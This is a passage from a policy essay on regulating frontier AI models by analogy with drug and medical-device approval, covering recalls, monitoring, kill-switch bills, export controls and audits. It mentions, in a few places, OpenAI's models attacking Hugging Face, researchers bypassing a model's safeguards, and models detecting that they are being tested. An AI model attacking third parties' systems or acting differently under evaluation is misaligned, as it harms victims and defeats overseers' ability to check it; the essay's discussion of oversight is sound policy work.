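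Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link in an earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. The researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for whether a device included hardware, so some of that difference may come from hardware too.

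Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls, affecting 60 of 950 devices, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That is about double the share for all devices that take the 510(k) route. The pattern is similar when each device is counted only once, in case a few devices with many recalls distorted the result. By that count, about 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Faults that appear this soon are the ones a longer trial or a limited release is most likely to catch.

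Other faults are harder to find before a product is on sale. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that people had not used them as the maker expected. A trial that follows the label closely would not reveal such problems.

Monitoring also missed many problems. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and the FDA's database of problem reports. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither. The search may have missed some because it failed to match a device's name, but a regulator that waited for such reports would probably have missed many faults. Recalls can also take years to resolve. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

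### How long harmful drugs stayed on sale

Drugs have a much longer record of withdrawals. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied drugs that companies or regulators around the world had withdrawn because of suspected side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first withdrawal in any country was 10 years, and a quarter took 19 years or more.

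The median time from a drug's launch to the first published report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal was four years, and the median from that report to the first withdrawal was three. In 71% of cases, the best evidence available for the decision to withdraw was reports of individual patients or similarly weak studies. Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw, and 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country.

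Deaths did not always speed up withdrawal. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), the same three researchers looked at 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 47% had not been withdrawn in any country two years after the first reported death. Doctors recorded a death linked to the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999.

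Some delays in withdrawing drugs were reasonable, since a single death among a drug's users doesn't prove that the drug caused it, and a risky drug may still save more people than it kills. The studies also include only withdrawn drugs, so they can't show what share of all drugs turned out to be harmful.

Both studies found that more recent drugs left the market sooner after launch, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because the recent drugs that took longest to be withdrawn are missing from the data. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the 2016 study only if a country withdrew it within about nine years, whereas one launched in 1965 had almost half a century. The same problem affects the 15-month figure for AI devices, many of which had been on sale for only a few years.

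### Approval, monitoring or both?

The approval process failed to stop many of these drugs, and regulators then took years to remove them through monitoring. How much a regulator should rely on approval and how much on monitoring depends on how long a product stays in use and how quickly monitoring works.

Suppose companies want to sell ten dangerous products, each of which would injure 20 people a month. Approval stops seven of them. Monitoring eventually removes any that are on sale. The total number of injuries would be:

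| | Sold for 10 years, withdrawn after 1 year | Used for 1 year, monitoring needs 1 year | Used for 1 year, withdrawn after 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 7,200 | 720 | 720 |
| Monitoring only | 2,400 | 2,400 | 200 |
| Both | 720 | 720 | 60 |

In this example, even slow monitoring of a long-lived product, such as a drug, prevents more harm than approval does. Slow monitoring is useless for an AI model that lasts a year, because the company replaces the model before anyone withdraws it. Drugs typically took three years to go from first report to withdrawal, and in that time a fault could pass through two or three generations of models.

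AI companies could be much faster than that. They can store conversations and search millions of them for a known fault, but somebody has to find the fault first. Suppose a health chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000 of them. If doctors review 1,000 random conversations a month, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault in the first month and a 70% chance within a year. By then it has affected about 1,200 people. Automatic screening could check every conversation, but it would catch the fault only if it recognized the advice as dangerous.

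The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approving a generative device in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The figures in the last column support that trade for common faults that monitoring can detect, but not for a fault that could cause a pandemic, because withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the harm. The offer may also change little in practice. Lenz says the FDA's device centre has already said in guidance that later data could settle some open questions, but has been reluctant to approve devices on that basis.

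### Switching off a model

Withdrawing an AI model can be far quicker than withdrawing a drug if the model is *hosted*, meaning that it runs on computers its developer controls and users reach it over the internet. For example, after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company cut off all users, then restored the models later that month. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to find weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them.

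A regulator that can suspend a model for a few days while it investigates can act before it is sure there is a problem. A suspension still harms customers, especially if a hospital or a bank has built a service on the model. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version. A similar requirement for hosted models would let a developer withdraw a faulty update without cutting off its customers, as long as the older version didn't have the same fault.

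None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. A regulator can order the developer to stop offering the download, but people who already have a copy can keep running it, alter it and pass it on. Unlike the remaining pills of a withdrawn drug, which run out or expire, the files can be copied indefinitely. The developer could publish a safer version, but people likely to misuse the old one have little reason to replace it.

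Published weights are hard to recall, so a regulator could approve the hosted version of a model first, monitor it for some months and then decide about the weights. Researchers and small companies that depend on open models would have to wait longer, and rare misuse might still not show up before that decision. A hosted model can become just as hard to recall if someone steals its weights, so approval would also need to depend on how well the developer protects them.

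### Powers to withdraw a model without approving it first

The European Union has chosen powers of withdrawal over premarket approval for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for new safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide risk. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

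Before asking for any of this, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case. This process suits a dispute over weak safeguards, but it would be too slow for a model that is attacking other companies' computers. In that case the Commission could skip the dialogue, which is optional.

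A bill in the US House of Representatives would require developers of the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Roll Call, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

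The larger fine is heavy for all but the biggest developers. One day's fine would equal 4% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the threshold California and New York use to define a large developer. But the bill lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents it covers. In particular, the agency would have to decide how to treat open models, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

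A shutdown order also works only if the government learns of the problem in time. An order could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI had reported the early signs of trouble or officials had been monitoring the agents.

Both approaches put the burden on the government to show that something is wrong, as the 1906 law did with drugs in the United States. The EU eases that burden by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, which gives the Commission some evidence to start from.

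Another remedy, which Lee and colleagues suggest for medical devices, is a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies data confirming that the device works. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for six months and renew the approval if evidence from real use was good enough. The developer would have to prove its case again, and a doubtful product would lose its approval if the regulator did nothing. However, the regulator would have to review each model every six months, and a hospital could lose a useful tool if the regulator fell behind. An expiry date would also have no effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

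## Deciding who may block a release, and under what law

The EU can act against a model after its release. In 2026, American lawmakers argued about what their government should be able to do before a release, and people used words like "review" and "vetting" for plans that would give the government very different powers.

The weakest power is access, which lets officials use a model before the public does. If they find a danger, they have to persuade the company to fix it. President Trump's June order provides for this kind of access, but companies can decline to give it. A law can go further by requiring testing, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would, but a company may still be free to release a model that does badly on the test.

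The government can stop a release only if it has the power to refuse it, and that power takes two forms. Under a *blocking power*, the regulator must act before the launch to stop it, as the FDA had to under the 1938 drug law. Under an *approval requirement*, the company cannot launch until the regulator agrees.

### The Senate talks

Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and give it access to a model 45 days before release. That is 15 days more than the June order allows, but still too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study with novices. Access alone would not let the board stop a release if it found something alarming. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the bill on September 29, 2026.

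Cruz was negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would let the government block certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a *duty of care*, an obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

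Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. This would move part of the burden of proof to the developer, but only when the secretary asked. The reported terms do not specify what happens if the proof is inadequate. The FDA must refuse a drug when it has too little information to judge whether the drug is safe. By contrast, a government that can block only models it judges unsafe might have to allow a poorly tested model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

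In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported on September 11 that the senators disagreed about how far to go. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws. On September 16, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organizations asked the Senate to let states pass stronger rules. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

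The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### A voluntary accord and a proposed ban

On the same day, the White House announced a voluntary accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Each company has now agreed to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to convene an independent board committee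 to review whether it is keeping its promises.

The accord gives a company's directors information they might otherwise lack, and a director who knows about a danger may find it hard to ignore. But a company could meet the first deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. Even if the audit goes badly, the accord lets the company decide whether to release the model.

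A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

A ban on superintelligent systems spares a regulator the difficult job of weighing their benefits against their risks. But the regulator would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. If it waited to test a finished model, the developer would already have built the banned system, but if it acted before training, it would have to rely on an indirect measure such as computing power.

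### Three bills with a power to refuse

Support for a power to block releases grew after the Senate talks stalled. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for a bipartisan law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

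The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would examine the models. The FRONTIER Act would also use such organizations, but it has no binding federal safety standards. This could make a refusal hard to defend, since the company could say it had broken no rule.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use would cover research models like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in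 AI research.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but they note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A whole generation of models could be released and replaced before then. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but this power would help only if someone noticed the emergency.

The bill's one Republican sponsor is Maloy, and the other two bills have none. The table shows how the plans compare.

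| Plan | Who would examine the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Warner bill | An AI Safety Board with 45 days' access | Warn the developer, since access alone does not stop a release |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Still in dispute | Block certain models judged unsafe, subject to a court challenge |
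| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Block a release, or order an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Withhold the approval a developer needs |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal agency would oversee advanced AI | Enforce a ban on superintelligence |

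### What the government can do without a new law

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 without waiting for Congress. It sent the company a confidential letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use the models. This was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

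The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and a Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

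The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version. Engineers can do that with effort, but the rules still don't treat sharing the compiled version with a foreigner in the country as an export. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation can be cheap and effective. But it would be odd for the rules to cover every question a foreigner asks because a few people might ask millions of questions to copy the model.

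In its order, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It did not explain which military uses it was worried about.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department first exempted a list of organizations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos*. It then lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That removed much of the reason for a court to settle the question.

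An export order is also a strange way to protect Americans from a dangerous model, because the order itself leaves them free to use it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a compulsory licensing system would need a statute, and that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to create the system without one. An administration that wants a reliable power to refuse approval will therefore have to get it from Congress.

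### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Critics have long warned of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Approval can help large companies because they can more easily afford it. A $10 million review would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 2% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $20 million half. Large companies can also influence the rules, because the companies with the most advanced models know the most about testing them, and officials writing the rules will ask for their advice.

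The June order offers some evidence of how this could happen. Just Security points out that the order directs officials to design the review with AI developers and mentions no other group. Developers and the government also choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early, but the order sets no criteria. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves to be chosen. Membership in this group has become one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

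If a bank gets a new model two months before its competitors, it can repair its software first, but it can also learn to use the model first. Early access that makes the public safer can therefore also be a commercial favour to the bank.

One reply is that the companies don't behave as though approval would protect them. Altman lobbied against it in June 2026, though he had asked for licences in 2023. But in the same month as that lobbying, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company wanted compulsory evaluations. A compulsory test that nobody can fail suits a large developer, which can afford it and gains credibility from it. Just Security suggests that large companies may also prefer informal influence over officials to a comprehensive law. If so, their opposition to approval is weak evidence that capture isn't a danger.

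The essay also argues that making the present process compulsory would lock in these advantages. That seems right for a process with secret criteria, but a statute could require published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal for rejected companies. A small firm without White House connections would be better off under those rules than under the current arrangement.

Capture is therefore a better argument against a badly designed regulator than against approval in general. But the risk remains, because the best AI testers can earn far more at the companies they would be judging, and a regulator that can't match that pay will depend on what the companies tell it.

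### Who controls the reviewers?

Politicians can also sway a regulator. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article described concerns that the centre, which is supposed to be independent, no longer was.

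A tester who knows that the president's staff are following a review may hesitate to fail a model from a company friendly to the president, or to pass one from a critic. The White House does have good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model, and informal reporting doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result.

The Center for American Progress warns that a president with secret control over releases could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats, hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in, or require a model to give politically acceptable answers before its release. These cases are hypothetical, and the centre opposes the Trump administration. But it can point to a real conflict, since the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months when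 the Commerce Department restricted the company's models.

In July the Trump administration began deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

The centre still wants the government to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It would require officials to disclose what they had done, let companies go to court and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. These safeguards would make a purely political refusal harder to hide. But courts are slow. A company that wins after six months would already have lost half the value of a model with a commercial life of 12 months. Officials may also have evidence, such as classified test results, that they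 can't show in open court.

The new bills would protect testing from political pressure better than they would protect the decision to block a release. The independent organizations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts might resist pressure to change a result, as long as the White House doesn't choose them. But the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, block a release. A law could instead give that power to a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms. A commission would be slower in an emergency, and presidents have challenged the independence of such commissions. A reasonable compromise would be to let the secretary block a release briefly in an emergency, but require the commission's agreement for a longer ban.

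Publishing test results would help with either arrangement. If everyone could see that two models had scored about the same, an official who blocked only one would have to explain why. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker.

### Is publishing a model a form of speech?

American courts rarely allow a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before anyone publishes it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified such a ban. If a model counts as speech, a law requiring official approval before its release could face the same objection.

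The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the government treated putting some encryption programs online as an export that needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his program, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, since programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. But the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

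Two later decisions still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also consider what the code does when they judge a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did on a computer, not at the ideas it expressed.

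How far these cases reach depends on what the government wants to stop:

- **A paper explaining how to train a model** is plainly speech, and a rule requiring approval for it would probably fail.
- **A model's source code** has some protection under *Junger* and *Corley*.
- **A model's weights** are a harder case. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a program, though researchers do learn from studying them. Their main purpose is to make a computer do something, so *Corley* suggests that the government would have some room to regulate them.
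- **Access to a hosted model** differs from all of these, because the company doesn't publish the model. Users could still argue that a ban keeps them from receiving information. The Legion Legaltech lawsuit argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects, according to Harvard Law Review.

The reason for a refusal would matter too. A regulator would be responding to what a model does if it blocked the model because tests showed it could hack into power stations, but censoring ideas if it blocked the model for criticizing the president. The government can't easily separate function from speech when a model explains how to make a virus, because the information itself is dangerous.

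The drug model conflicts more deeply with the law on licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get a censor's permission for each film. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. Drug law puts the burden on the maker and lets the FDA delay its decision. If judges saw an AI approval law as a licence to speak, they might require the regulator to meet the same burden and deadline as the censor. They could decide that these safeguards didn't apply if they thought the law regulated how a product functions, regardless of what it says.

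The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would be easier to defend than full approval because it makes the government act first and lets the company appeal, although *Freedman* requires the censor, not the company, to start the court case. The free-speech objection is strongest for published weights, where a review before release is also most useful. The White House's voluntary review avoids this hardest case because it exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

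### What lawsuits can prevent

Many critics of approval would rather let people sue. *Liability* makes a developer pay for harm its product causes, which gives it a reason to be careful without delaying the product's release. It can cover dangers no regulator thought of, because the company pays for whatever goes wrong. It worked slowly against many harmful drugs, but a developer that has lost one large case will probably test its next model more thoroughly.

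The SAFE AI Act would combine government testing with liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example of what this liability could cover, because the victim was known, investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's models, and the damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay for.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $750 billion in harm, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $7.5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though everyone else would be much better off. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available for damages, but no insurer could easily cover a pandemic.

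Proof is another obstacle. If a terrorist uses three models and a library to plan an attack, a court may not be able to tell which of them made the difference. A law about a model's unintended actions might not apply, because the model did what its user asked.

### What disclosure and audits can prevent

*Disclosure* laws make companies tell the public or the government what they know. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws cost little and cause almost no delay. They let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, and they give courts and regulators evidence for later cases.

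A company can only disclose what it has noticed. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a duty to report would have helped only if it had covered the early warning signs inside OpenAI as well as confirmed incidents. Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from announcing a risk honestly and releasing the model anyway.

An *independent audit* goes further, because someone outside the company checks its claims. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for truly independent monitors inside AI companies and said Congress would have to require them. A monitor present all year can see internal models and early warnings that a review just before release would miss.

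The weak point is the auditor's dependence on the company. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose a customer. A law could have the regulator assign the auditor, even if the company still pays for the audit, and require the auditor to send its findings to the regulator and the company at the same time.

Even a fully independent auditor faces the same technical limits as a government reviewer. It can miss a rare failure, or test a model that detects it is being tested. If the auditor finds a serious danger, it can advise the company not to release the model, but someone else needs the power to block the release.
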